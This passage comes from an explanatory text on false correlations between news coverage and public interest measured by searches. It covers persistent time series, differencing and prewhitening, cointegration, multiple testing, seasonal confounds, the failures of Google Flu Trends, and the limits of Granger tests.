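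The table gives results for independent random walks. The usual threshold is the value above which a correlation is significant at the 5 percent level in the standard test with 2,000 observations. The proper threshold is the value that only 5 percent of unrelated pairs exceed. The proper threshold for Pearson comes from a 10,000-step simulation by Ernst and colleagues. The other figures in the last two columns come from Xie and Zhu's 2,000-step simulations.

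| Coefficient | Limiting standard deviation | Usual threshold | Proper threshold | Share of pairs beyond ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.49 | 0.044 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Spearman | 0.47 | 0.044 | 0.81 | 37% |
| Kendall | 0.33 | 0.029 | 0.60 | 14% |

At 2,000 observations, the usual Spearman and Kendall tests found a link in about 94 percent of the unrelated pairs. More data raises the chance of a false positive because the correlations stay as spread out as before while the significance threshold keeps shrinking (Caie and Blohm, 2024, *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships*).

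Distance correlation, another common safeguard, fails in the same way. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, for independent observations, detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) simulated pairs of independent walks with 50 to 5,000 steps. The average distance correlation between the walks was about 0.50 at every length, while the average between their individual steps fell from 0.24 to 0.025 as the walks got longer.

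The other safeguard, a permutation test, gives false positives when series are persistent. The analyst shuffles the dates of one series many times and checks how often the shuffled data produce as large a correlation as the original data. Shuffling removes the persistence that caused the correlation, so the shuffled data nearly always correlate less strongly. Zhu and Xie proved that the probability of the test finding a link between unrelated random walks approaches 1 as the walks get longer.

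Tests that use the proper threshold control false positives but can miss real relationships. Xie and Zhu built pairs of random walks in which each step of the second is an exact function of the same step of the first (its square, shifted and rescaled). With the proper thresholds, the rank tests detect a link in these pairs only about 5 percent of the time, no more often than in pairs of unrelated walks.

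### Series that are persistent but stationary

Public interest is rarely an exact random walk, so its autoregressive coefficient is usually below 1. Chance correlations between two such series shrink as the sample grows, but if the coefficients are high, they vary much more widely than chance correlations between series of the same length without autocorrelation.

For two independent stationary series, the variance of the correlation is approximately

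$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k),$$

where $\rho_x(k)$ is the autocorrelation of $x$ at a distance of $k$ periods and $\rho_y(k)$ is that of $y$. The autocorrelations appear as products because two weeks give overlapping evidence about the link only if both series carry over from one week to the other. If each series depends only on its previous value, with coefficients $a$ and $b$, then $\rho_x(k)=a^{|k|}$ and $\rho_y(k)=b^{|k|}$. The sum becomes $1 + 2(ab + a^2b^2 + \dots)$, which gives

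$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}.$$

Ernst and Huang (2025), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, studied the case in which the two coefficients are equal and calculated exact variances for short samples. With a coefficient of 0.1, the exact variance was 10 percent above the large-sample limit for 10 observations and 1.5 percent above it for 60. The limit is a less accurate approximation when the series are more persistent.

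Suppose a researcher has two years of weekly data, or 104 observations, on searches for a topic and on news volume for something unrelated. If both coefficients are 0.9, then $ab = 0.81$ and the second fraction is $1.81/0.19 = 9.5$. The variance is $9.5/104 = 0.092$, and the standard deviation is 0.30 instead of the 0.098 that independent weeks would give. The 104 weeks are worth about as much as $104/9.5$, or 11, independent ones. The table repeats the calculation for other coefficients:

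| Both coefficients | Equivalent independent weeks | Standard deviation of $r$ | Proper 5% threshold | Unrelated pairs that pass the usual threshold of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 62 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 23 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 53% |

With persistence coefficients of 0.9, about half of all unrelated pairs would therefore appear to have a statistically significant link. Measles searches had a coefficient of 0.8. If measles coverage is equally persistent, a same-week correlation of 0.8 between searches and coverage is well above the proper threshold of 0.41 and good evidence of some link. A correlation of 0.35 between measles searches and stories about a football club is above the usual threshold but still quite likely to be chance.

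The formula depends on the product of the coefficients, so one persistent series has little effect if the other is not persistent. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0, the product is zero and the usual threshold is correct. With 0.9 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.13, about the same as when both are 0.5.

### Regressions on persistent series

A researcher who runs a regression of searches on news volume faces the same problem. With one predictor, the usual test of the coefficient uses the t-statistic, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. It depends on the correlation alone:

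$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

A t-statistic beyond about ±2 counts as significant. Two independent random walks can easily have a correlation of 0.5, which gives a t-statistic of 5.8 with 104 observations and 25.8 with 2,000.

The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold demonstrated the problem in simulations in 1974, and Peter Phillips explained it mathematically in 1986. According to Ernst and colleagues, Phillips proved that when one independent random walk is regressed on another, the t-statistic grows without limit as the sample gets longer, and so does the F-statistic, which tests all the predictors together. Statisticians call the result a spurious regression. In *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, Johansen (2007) proposes distinguishing the empirical correlation, calculated from the data, from the population correlation of the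 process that generated them. Two independent random walks have a population correlation of zero on any given date, but the empirical correlation of one pair over time need not be close to zero.

*Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (Spanos, 2016) illustrates spurious regression by using Yule's data to regress the death rate on the Church's share of marriages. The share appeared to explain about 90 percent of the variation in the death rate, and its coefficient was 21 times its standard error. But the residuals, the differences between the actual death rates and those the regression predicted, had clear trends and cycles instead of the random scatter expected from a sound regression. Checking the residuals for autocorrelation is therefore a useful first test of any reported link between news and public interest.

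### Differencing

The simplest remedy is differencing, which ARIMA models use to remove trends. The analyst correlates weekly changes instead of levels, and for a random walk the changes are the independent steps. In Xie and Zhu's simulations, the correlation between two independent walks had a standard deviation of about 0.49 at every length. The correlation between their steps had a standard deviation of about 0.10 with 100 observations and 0.04 with 500, as the ordinary theory predicts.

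Subtracting the best-fitting straight line from each of two unrelated random walks does not reliably prevent spurious correlation. A random walk has no fixed trend to remove, so the remaining series still wander and can correlate by chance.

Differencing can, however, remove much of a real signal when the data are noisy. Suppose that true interest in a topic follows an autoregressive model with a coefficient of 0.9, and that searches and page views each measure it with independent random errors whose variance is a tenth of that of true interest. The levels of the two series then have a correlation of $1/1.1$, or 0.91. Weekly changes in true interest have only $2 \times (1-0.9) = 0.2$ times the variance of its level, while differencing doubles the variance of the errors from 0.1 to 0.2. Half the variance of each differenced series is therefore noise, and the correlation between them falls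 to $0.2/(0.2+0.2)$, or 0.5. This is a concern for rare search terms because Google samples its searches.

Differencing also discards information about levels. If searches for a disease are unusually high relative to its news coverage, they may be about to fall, but weekly changes don't show this.

Differencing can also remove too much persistence or too little. Yule pointed out that differencing a purely random series creates autocorrelation, because neighboring differences share a value and therefore have a correlation of −0.5. He also studied series whose changes are themselves persistent, such as interest in a topic that grows faster and faster for months. The weekly changes in two such series can still correlate by chance, so the series may need differencing twice.

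### Filtering each series by its own model

Prewhitening is a more flexible remedy. The analyst fits an autoregressive model to each series, keeps only the part that the series' own past did not predict, and correlates what is left. For a series with mean zero and a coefficient of 0.8, the filtered value is

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t - 0.8\,x_{t-1}.$$

Differencing is the special case in which the coefficient is 1. Spanos applied this kind of filter to Yule's data, removing the trends and the influence of the previous two years from both series. The correlation fell from 0.952 to 0.003.

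Because the variance of a chance correlation depends on the product of the two series' autocorrelation coefficients, filtering one series is enough to make the usual threshold roughly valid. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Ogburn (2024), in *Nonsense Associations in Markov Random Fields with Pairwise Dependence*, found a similar result for data on networks and grids. If the predictor's values are independent of one another, ordinary regression tests produce false positives at the stated rate even when the errors are positively dependent, although many textbooks recommend modified methods in that case.

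Using a different filter for each series can blur the timing of a real link. Suppose that news leads searches by exactly one week, that news has a coefficient of 0.8, and that the analyst filters searches with a coefficient of 0.6. Part of the older news then remains in the filtered searches, so they also correlate with coverage from two, three and more weeks earlier, and the lead time appears as a spread of lags instead of one. Applying the news filter to both series keeps the one-week link unchanged. A regression with autoregressive errors also filters both series with one coefficient, which is why the news term in the measles forecast was $\beta(x_t - \phi x_{t-1})$.

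Any filter the analyst uses removes slow movements, whether or not they are real. If a year of growing coverage gradually raises public interest in a topic, most of that shared rise looks like ordinary persistence in each series, and filtering removes it. A weak correlation after filtering therefore shows that week-to-week surprises in news and searches are only weakly related, but it doesn't rule out a slower influence.

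### Cointegration

Some pairs of wandering series do have a lasting relationship, and differencing would discard it. Two random walks are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary. For searches $y_t$ and news volume $x_t$, this means that each may drift anywhere, but the gap

$$u_t = y_t - c - \beta x_t$$

keeps returning to zero. The economists Robert Engle and Clive Granger set out the standard method in 1987. The analyst estimates $c$ and $\beta$ by an ordinary regression and then tests whether the gap is stationary. This test needs stricter thresholds than usual, because the regression has already chosen the values that make the gap as small as possible.

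If the series pass, the gap can help with forecasting through an error-correction model:

$$y_{t+1} - y_t = -\gamma\,u_t + \text{terms for recent changes} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Suppose that $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so that 400 stories a week correspond to a search index of 50. If the index is now 70, the gap is 20 points, and with $\gamma = 0.3$ the model predicts that the index will fall by 6 points next week, apart from the effect of recent changes. A model that used only weekly changes would omit this correction.

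Cointegration testing assumes that the relationship between two series stays the same, but a change in a news archive's sources can suddenly alter it, and a real relationship may then fail the test. The test can also miss useful short-term signals, such as a news burst that raises searches for two weeks when the two series otherwise drift apart. If the series are persistent but stationary, cointegration does not apply, and filtering is the better choice.

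### Choosing among many keywords and lags

All of these thresholds are for a single comparison that the researcher chose in advance, but few studies of news or search data make only one. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated keywords that have no persistence, the chance that at least one passes a 5 percent test is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. If all the series have coefficients of 0.9 and the analyst uses the usual threshold on 104 weeks of data, about 10 of the 20 should pass.

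*Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords* (Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed, 2013) shows how convincing the best-scoring keywords can look. It responds to an earlier paper that used Google searches to predict the Dow Jones index. The earlier paper's trading rule compared a week's searches for a word with their recent average, then bet that the index would fall if searches were above average and rise if they were below. The best word, "debt", had a t-statistic of 2.3 and was widely discussed in the press, but "color" came second with 2.2.

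Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed applied almost the same rule to a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, using the names of 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games. They compared the results with those for finance terms:

| Group | Highest t-statistics |
|---|---|
| Illnesses | bone cancer 2.4, gout 2.2, alopecia 2.2 |
| Classic cars | Shelby GT 500 2.4, Alfa Romeo Spider 1.7, Iso Grifo 1.7 |
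| Arcade games | Moon Patrol 2.7, Crystal Castles 2.4, Street Fighter 2.3 |
| Finance terms | investment 2.0, Nasdaq 2.0, bonds 1.9 |

Among 400 unrelated terms, about 20 should have t-statistics beyond 1.95 in either direction by chance, so a 2.7 for an arcade game is unremarkable. These results come from the number of terms tested, not from persistence. Searches are persistent, but weekly stock returns are close to independent, so the product of their autocorrelations is near zero.

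Showing that a keyword works under many settings is a common but weak defense of it. Nearby settings use almost the same data, so a lucky keyword tends to be lucky in all of them. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed varied the number of weeks in the recent average from 2 to 30. "Debt" kept the same sign at nearly every length, with t-statistics mostly between 1 and 2. "Moon Patrol" did much better, and its t-statistics stayed high over a wider range.

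They also found that hindsight had biased the earlier paper's word list, which came from issues of the *Financial Times* from 2004 to 2011. The paper used words that were prominent in 2011, after the financial crisis, to "predict" prices in 2004. Anyone who studies news and public interest by starting from topics that became famous makes the same mistake, because the choice of topics already reflects the later surge in interest.

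Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed found no useful predictive information in any of the four groups of words when they used a more elaborate trading system. But they reported steady profits from other keywords matched to suitable assets, and concluded that search data contain some predictive information. That evidence is weaker than the evidence for their warning, because they called the results preliminary and referred readers to an internal report by Challet's company for more information.

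Searching over lags can make a chance correlation look like a real delay. An analyst who wants to know how far news leads searches may correlate this week's searches with news from the same week and from each of the previous eight weeks, then report the lag with the highest correlation. If the two series are unrelated and both have coefficients of 0.9, the same theory that gives the variance formula implies that chance correlations at neighboring lags are almost identical. Across many such pairs of series, the correlations at one lag and the next would themselves have a correlation of 0.99, and those eight weeks apart about 0.79. Plotted against the lag, the values form a smooth hump with a clear peak, but that peak could have fallen anywhere.

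Filtering makes the lags nearly independent, so false peaks become isolated spikes, but the analyst still has to account for the number of correlations tested. Testing nine lags gives a 37 percent chance of at least one false positive. Twenty keywords at nine lags make 180 tests, of which about nine should pass by chance. To keep the chance of any false positive at about 5 percent, the correlation threshold for 104 filtered weeks would have to rise from 0.19 to about 0.36, which would hide weaker real effects. The usual alternative is to choose the keyword and lag on one part of the data and test them on another. Researchers can also run the whole search on news topics that can't plausibly matter, as in the arcade-game test, and check how strongly the best one correlates.

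## How do seasons, cycles and shared events produce false leads?

Most chance correlations disappear when an analyst tests them on new data, but correlations that come from the calendar recur every year, so they can pass the test and look like real leads.

### Two cycles out of step

Suppose that newspapers run most of their hay-fever stories in late April, because editors plan ahead for the season, and that people search for "hay fever" most often three weeks later, when their symptoms are worst. The searchers have not read the stories, and the editors have not looked at the searches. With $t$ in weeks, news volume $x_t$ and searches $y_t$ might follow

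$$x_t = 200 + 100\cos\frac{2\pi(t+3)}{52}, \qquad y_t = 50 + 20\cos\frac{2\pi t}{52}.$$

Over whole years, the correlation between two such waves is the cosine of the phase gap, the distance between their peaks expressed as an angle. A gap of three weeks out of 52 is $2\pi \times 3/52 = 0.36$ radians, or about 21 degrees, and its cosine is 0.94. If the analyst compares each week's searches with the news from three weeks earlier, the peaks line up and the correlation rises to 1. The news does come first, but the searches would stay the same if editors dropped every hay-fever story.

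Even the direction of the lead depends partly on the analyst's choice. Suppose news and searches follow the same pattern, repeated exactly each year, with news peaking three weeks before searches. News then also peaks 49 weeks after the previous year's searches, and the correlation is 1 at both lags. Analysts report the shorter lag because it seems more plausible.

The false lead also improves forecasts. Add independent noise to both series, with a standard deviation of 5 points for searches and 25 stories for news, and forecast searches three weeks ahead. With a long history to learn from, the best linear forecasts have these root-mean-square errors:

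| Other predictors | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| This week's searches | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Sine and cosine terms for the season | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The story count improves the forecast only because it indicates the time of year. In a model with no seasonal terms, adding news cuts the error by 23 percent, and the gain lasts on new data as long as the cycle keeps its shape. News would also pass a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve a prediction of another series made from its own past values. The gain vanishes once the model includes sine and cosine terms, which indicate the time of year without noise.

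### The calendars that matter

In daily data, the working week is the most common source of false links. Newsrooms publish less at weekends, and people search less for anything to do with work or school. Two unrelated series that average 100 on weekdays and 60 at weekends, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 10 points, have a correlation of 0.77. An analyst can remove the pattern with a dummy variable for each day of the week or with seven-day totals. The totals should cover the previous seven days, because one centered on today includes three future days. Mismatched day boundaries can also create a false lead. If a news archive ends its day at midnight UTC and the search data end theirs at midnight in New York, coverage of a Tuesday-evening event in New York carries Wednesday's date, and searches seem to lead news by a day.

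Searches for "photosynthesis" drop abruptly when the summer holiday begins and recover when classes resume, so a seasonal curve made of one or two smooth waves fits them badly. A dummy variable for term time works better, but it needs local dates because some American districts start in early August and others in September.

Flu season is harder to adjust for because its timing varies from year to year. Ordinary seasons peaked anywhere from the last week of December to the middle of March in the national data used in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). Week-of-year terms capture only the average season, so when flu comes early, flu stories and flu searches both rise ahead of schedule and remain correlated after the adjustment. Adding the latest official flu figures to the baseline removes more of this shared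 movement.

For annual summits, the analyst should mark the announced dates instead of the week number. The United Nations climate conference opened on November 6 in 2022 and on November 30 in 2023, so a model that repeated the previous year's pattern would have forecast the 2023 surge more than three weeks early. Journalists also publish previews, so coverage tends to rise before public interest does. Separate dummies for the weeks before, during and after the announced dates give the model the information in this early coverage without story counts.

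Elections need the same treatment, but there are rarely enough of them. If searches for "immigration" rose by 40 points in one election autumn and by 60 in the next, the average is 50, but the standard 95 percent interval runs from −77 to 177 because there are only two observations. Six elections with the same average and spread would narrow it to between 35 and 65. Daily data don't help, because 700 days around two elections still contain only two elections. With a single election, the estimated effect also includes everything else that happened that autumn, such as the pandemic in 2020. Google's data now cover six presidential elections, though the company changed its methods along the way. A researcher with data on only one or two elections can leave out the election months and say so, or use countries that vote on different dates.

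### Events that move both series

Filtering each series by its own past removes much chance correlation, but not correlation caused by a shared event. An earthquake, for example, causes an unexpected jump in both news coverage and searches. If reporters file stories within the hour and most people search that evening, hourly data show news leading searches, even if people searched because they felt the shaking. To separate the effects, the analyst needs to add a measure of the event itself to the model, such as the earthquake's magnitude or, for a measles outbreak, the number of confirmed cases, and check whether news still improves the forecast.

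A lead that comes from a shared event can still be useful to a forecaster. Journalists may learn of a measles outbreak before most parents do, and the story count is then an early measure of the outbreak. The count becomes unreliable when the relationship between coverage and the event changes, for example because editors have tired of the subject.

### One huge story lowers every other share

Most search data and many news data are shares of a total, and a single huge story changes the total. Suppose that a war breaks out and adds 12,500 stories and 100 million searches to an ordinary week, while coverage of measles and searches for it stay exactly the same:

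| | Ordinary week | Week the war begins |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 50,000 | 62,500 |
| Measles stories | 500 | 500 |
| Measles share of stories | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| All searches | 1,000 million | 1,100 million |
| Measles searches | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Measles share of searches | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The topic's share of news falls by 20 percent and its share of searches by 9 percent. The shares of football, mortgages and every other topic whose counts did not change fall by the same percentages. All of these shares rise together two weeks later, when the war coverage subsides.

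The statistician Karl Pearson described this kind of correlation between ratios in the 1890s. Suppose that measles stories and measles searches vary independently, each with a standard deviation equal to a fraction $c_m$ of its mean, and that the two totals move in step with a fraction $c_T$. The correlation between the two shares is then roughly

$$r \approx \frac{c_T^2}{c_T^2 + c_m^2}.$$

Dividing unrelated counts by totals that rise and fall together can make the resulting shares correlate. If the counts and the totals all vary by 10 percent, the shares have a correlation of 0.5. If the counts, such as those of measles stories and measles searches, vary by 50 percent while the totals still vary by 10 percent, the correlation drops to 0.04. The problem is therefore worst for steady topics that rarely make headlines.

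Raw counts avoid this problem, and Wikipedia page views already come as counts. For Google data, the analyst can divide the topic's share by the share of a steady reference topic, which cancels out the total. Both remedies still show a real loss of attention, as they should. If the war takes reporters off the measles story, the count of measles stories also falls.

### How Google chose its flu terms

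Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, had several of these problems at once. It used searches to predict the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published with a delay of one to two weeks. News coverage that made healthy people search was therefore a source of error.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how Google chose the terms. They took the 50 million most common American searches and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches in nine regions. They then tested how well each search on its own matched the CDC's figures, ranked the searches by their average correlation across the regions, and added up the shares of the best ones. Forty-five terms gave the best estimates for weeks left out of the fitting. With $Q$ as the combined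 share and $I$ as the share of doctor visits, the model was

$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \alpha \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon,$$

with a single coefficient $\alpha$ for the whole country.

All 45 search terms in the flu model concerned flu or related illnesses. Of the next 55 in the ranking, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including searches about high school basketball, and those 19 made up more than half of the group's search volume. Accuracy dropped steeply when the 81st term, "oscar nominations", was added to the model. Searches about basketball and the Oscars peak in winter, as flu does.

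Ginsberg and colleagues required each search to match flu levels in all nine regions. This eliminates many chance matches, but seasonal matches survive because winter comes to all nine regions at about the same time. The CDC also published no figures outside flu season, so Google fitted the model only to the colder months. The model's average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.90 in the fitting period and 0.97 over 42 later weeks. But those weeks covered another ordinary winter, so the result could not show whether the model was tracking flu or the season.

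### The misses of 2009 and 2012–13

A new flu strain, H1N1, began spreading across the United States in April 2009, when flu season is normally ending. Olson and colleagues added up how far visits for flu-like illness exceeded their expected level in each week of that first wave. Google's estimates captured 3 percent of the excess nationally and 2 percent in New York City. Yet the weekly estimates explained 91 percent of the variation in the national figures, because correlation does not depend on the size of the movements.

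*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, reported a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave. The team left out two weeks of intense media attention, which probably explains much of the disagreement with Olson and colleagues. Nearly half of the original model's search volume came from searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people made fewer of these searches than the model expected. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the illness. Lecture slides from SISMID (2022), a summer institute on infectious-disease modeling, include a joke that the system was good at predicting "fall-winter, not flu", meaning that it tracked the season rather than the illness.

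Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with data from the first wave. The new version had about 160 terms, and 72 percent of them contained the word "flu", up from 14 percent. It tracked the autumn wave well nationally. But people who have just watched a flu report are also likely to type terms that name the disease.

The rebuilt model badly overestimated the 2012–13 season. For the week of January 13, 2013, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56 percent of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 4.52 percent. Olson and colleagues found that over the full season it overstated the excess by a factor of 2.7, signaled the start of the epidemic eight weeks early and placed the peak three weeks late.

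### Did the news cause the overestimate?

Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that searches by worried healthy people might inflate Google's flu estimates. Their colleagues Copeland, Romano and others concluded in *Google Disease Trends* (2013) that this had happened. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's search terms in 2008, traffic for that term rose immediately. Google therefore built detectors to remove sudden spikes, assuming that spikes caused by news usually last three to seven days. In 2012–13 the extra searches lasted all season, and the detectors missed them.

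Searches for a disease can surge when very few people have it. In *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear*, Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015) studied the American Ebola scare of 2014. By the end of October, doctors had confirmed four cases in the country, yet Americans had searched for "Ebola" about 26 million times in six weeks. *Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) examined four flu outbreaks in which Google's estimates were far too high, and concluded that search data become less reliable as people's searches depend more on what others are doing.

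In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) doubted that media coverage was the main cause of the overestimates. The rebuilt model had already overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and it was about 65 percent too high in the first week of 2012, well before the heavy coverage. Google Flu Trends had also performed fairly well during the bird-flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when coverage was probably at least as intense. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine had altered what people typed.

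Their comparison with earlier scares is weaker than it looks because Google fitted the rebuilt model to data that included the bird-flu season and the first pandemic wave. The autumn of 2009 is better evidence because Google made those estimates in real time. The model's design also contributed to the error. When Copeland and colleagues gave each search term its own weight instead of adding the terms together, the estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56 to 5.82 percent, although they chose this method after seeing the season's data. A reanalysis, *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024), attributes much of the error in 2011–12 to the model losing accuracy as it aged. News coverage probably added to an existing overestimate.

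### Adding the official data

Google did not update the model between September 2009 and August 2013, and left the CDC's new reports out of it during each season. Yet the errors followed a pattern, since an overestimate one week usually meant another the next. Lazer and colleagues used this pattern in a simple correction. With $C_t$ as the CDC's figure, $G_t$ as Google's estimate and $w_t$ as an effect for the week of the year, their model is

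$$C_t = \alpha + \beta_1 G_t + \beta_2 C_{t-2} + \beta_3 (G_{t-2} - C_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (G_{t-3} - C_{t-3}) + w_t.$$

The two differences are Google's errors from two and three weeks ago, the latest weeks for which the CDC has reported. In 2013–14, after Google had modified its system to dampen media spikes, its estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.211 percentage points. A model using only past CDC figures and the week of the year had an error of 0.233, and the combined model had an error of 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to establish the difference, but it was statistically significant across the ten federal health regions.

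Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, went further. Their model, ARGO, combines past CDC figures, including those from earlier seasons, with individual search terms, and refits all the weights every week on the previous two years. The table gives mean absolute errors relative to a persistence forecast of the CDC figure:

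| Method | 2009–2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 5.03 |
| Three past CDC figures | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Three past CDC figures plus Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Google Flu Trends was less accurate than repeating an earlier flu figure, and adding its estimates to a short autoregressive model helped only slightly. Search data did help once the model could reweight the search terms. ARGO, one such model, kept an average of 14 of 100 candidate terms each week because most terms added no information beyond the past flu figures.

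Google adopted the same principle for the 2014–15 season. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) announced a model that took in CDC data as the season progressed. Google closed the public service in August 2015 and offered its search data to research institutions instead.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics of the system were too harsh, since the CDC's own first report for a week is also inaccurate and changes as late data arrive. They found that, excluding 2012–13, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times that of the first reports. Correcting each estimate with the previous three weeks of data cut Google's error by 44 percent. Adding the corrected estimates to an ARIMA model of the official data reduced the model's average squared error by about 21 percent at horizons of one to four weeks, partly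 because searches supplied one more week of information. In 2012–13 the correction cut Google's squared error from 5.75 to 0.62, but a forecast from the official data alone had an error of 0.43.

### Unemployment on television and in searches

The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media And Search Attention To Unemployment* compares American searches for "unemployment" with the official unemployment rate from January 2004 to August 2019. The correlation is 0.93, but the rate rose ahead of searches until searches jumped in November 2008, and it led again on the way down. GDELT concludes that searches reacted to unemployment rather than predicting it. Searches for "employment" fell almost steadily from 2004 and showed little effect from the recession, so a researcher who had picked that word would have found no link.

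GDELT also counted mentions of unemployment and related words on CNN, MSNBC and Fox News from July 2009. Television coverage, searches and the official rate all moved closely together, though coverage had more spikes and searches varied more with the seasons. This is weak evidence that coverage predicts searches, because the television data begin near the worst of the recession and cover one long recovery, so any series that declined through the 2010s would match them. The state of the economy could have driven all three.

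Scheduled data releases are another shared cause of news coverage and searches. The government usually publishes the unemployment rate on the first Friday of the month, which gives reporters a story and the public a reason to search on the same day. A fair baseline for forecasting these searches would include the release dates, the season and the latest published rate.

Fox News began to mention unemployment more than the other two channels did in early 2017, at about the time the rate's decline slowed. According to GDELT, the channel's attention grew well before the slowdown was obvious in the official data. But a new president took office that January, which could also have changed what Fox covered, and one episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

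## What is a fair test of a news predictor?

The hay-fever story count led searches and correlated strongly with them, but it improved the forecasts only because the baseline had no seasonal terms. A fair test includes everything the forecaster already knows in the baseline, then measures how much the news improves the forecast. Many studies instead use the Granger test, whose baseline is usually just the target's own past values.

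### The Granger test

Clive Granger proposed the test in 1969. The analyst fits two regressions to the same weeks of data. The first predicts public interest $y_t$ from its own past values:

$$y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\, y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The second adds past values of the media signal $x_t$:

$$y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\, y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\beta_j\, x_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t.$$

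Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the sums of squared residuals from the first and second regressions over $n$ weeks. The second regression always fits at least as well, because it could set every $\beta_j$ to zero. The F statistic compares the improvement with what $q$ useless predictors would typically produce:

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/q}{S_1/(n-p-q-1)}.$$

If $F$ exceeds its threshold, researchers say news "Granger-causes" searches. They usually also test whether searches Granger-cause news, and both tests can be positive.

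Suppose an analyst has 104 weeks of data and uses two past values of each series, and that adding news lowers the sum of squared residuals from 5,200 to 4,800. Then $F = (400/2)/(4{,}800/99) = 4.1$, which is above the 5 percent threshold of 3.1. But the typical error falls only from 7.1 to 6.8 index points, about 4 percent. With ten years of weekly data, a 0.6 percent reduction in the typical error would be enough to pass the test. A significant result therefore shows that the link is probably not zero, but the improvement may be too small for a forecaster to notice.

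Even the 4 percent is probably too high, because the analyst measured it on the same weeks used to fit the coefficients. The thresholds are also valid only for stationary series and a single test, so they are too low for an analyst who has tried many keywords and lags.

### Why passing does not show cause

A Granger test measures prediction, and one series can predict another without affecting it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, searches for "loss of smell" often rose one to three weeks before reported cases did. Infections caused both, but people searched soon after they noticed the symptom, while their cases entered the official count only after a test. Searches could therefore pass a Granger test for cases without causing any infections. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) reviews earlier studies,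 including some that found the opposite order, especially after news reports had made the symptom widely known.

The common driver can be added to both regressions if it has been measured, as the earthquake's magnitude has, but nobody counts infections directly. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) proposes a modified test for unmeasured drivers.

A coarse time step can even reverse the apparent direction of a lead. Suppose that each day's searches for "measles" are exactly proportional to the previous day's news volume, but the analyst has only Monday-to-Sunday totals. Six-sevenths of the effect then falls within the same week, and the Granger test uses only earlier weeks as predictors. Last week's searches reflect news from the previous Sunday through last Saturday, so with both series in the same units, last week's news total minus its search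 total equals last Sunday's news minus the previous Sunday's. Because news volume persists from day to day, a high count last Sunday suggests a busy start to this week. Past searches therefore improve the forecast of news even when the model already includes past news, and the test indicates that searches lead coverage.

*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) uses simulations to show how to limit this problem. The paper generated pairs of series in which one led the other, then thinned the data by skipping or averaging time points. Two methods were more robust than testing each direction separately. One compared the strength of the link in the two directions, and the other checked whether the lead reversed when the series ran backward. Neither produced a false lead in these simulations. Thinning does not always create a false lead, and *Detectability of Granger causality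 for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) reports none in its simplest model. The most direct remedy is to use daily data.

### Setting up a test on new data

An out-of-sample test imitates what a forecaster would have done at the time, so it needs the right vintage of the data, the version that existed on that date. If a news archive added 300 local papers in 2025 and loaded their back issues, its story counts for 2022 are now higher than any forecaster saw in 2022. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends reconstructing past data as they stood at each moment, including later revisions. Often nobody saved the old versions, and the researcher can only save today's copy, record the download date and call the result a pseudo-out-of-sample test.

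The model may use only news that was available when each forecast was made. A forecast made on Friday morning can't use Friday evening's stories, and if the archive takes a day to process new material, the forecast can't use Thursday's either. Scaling story counts by their average over the full period, or picking the keyword that works best over all the years, breaks the same rule.

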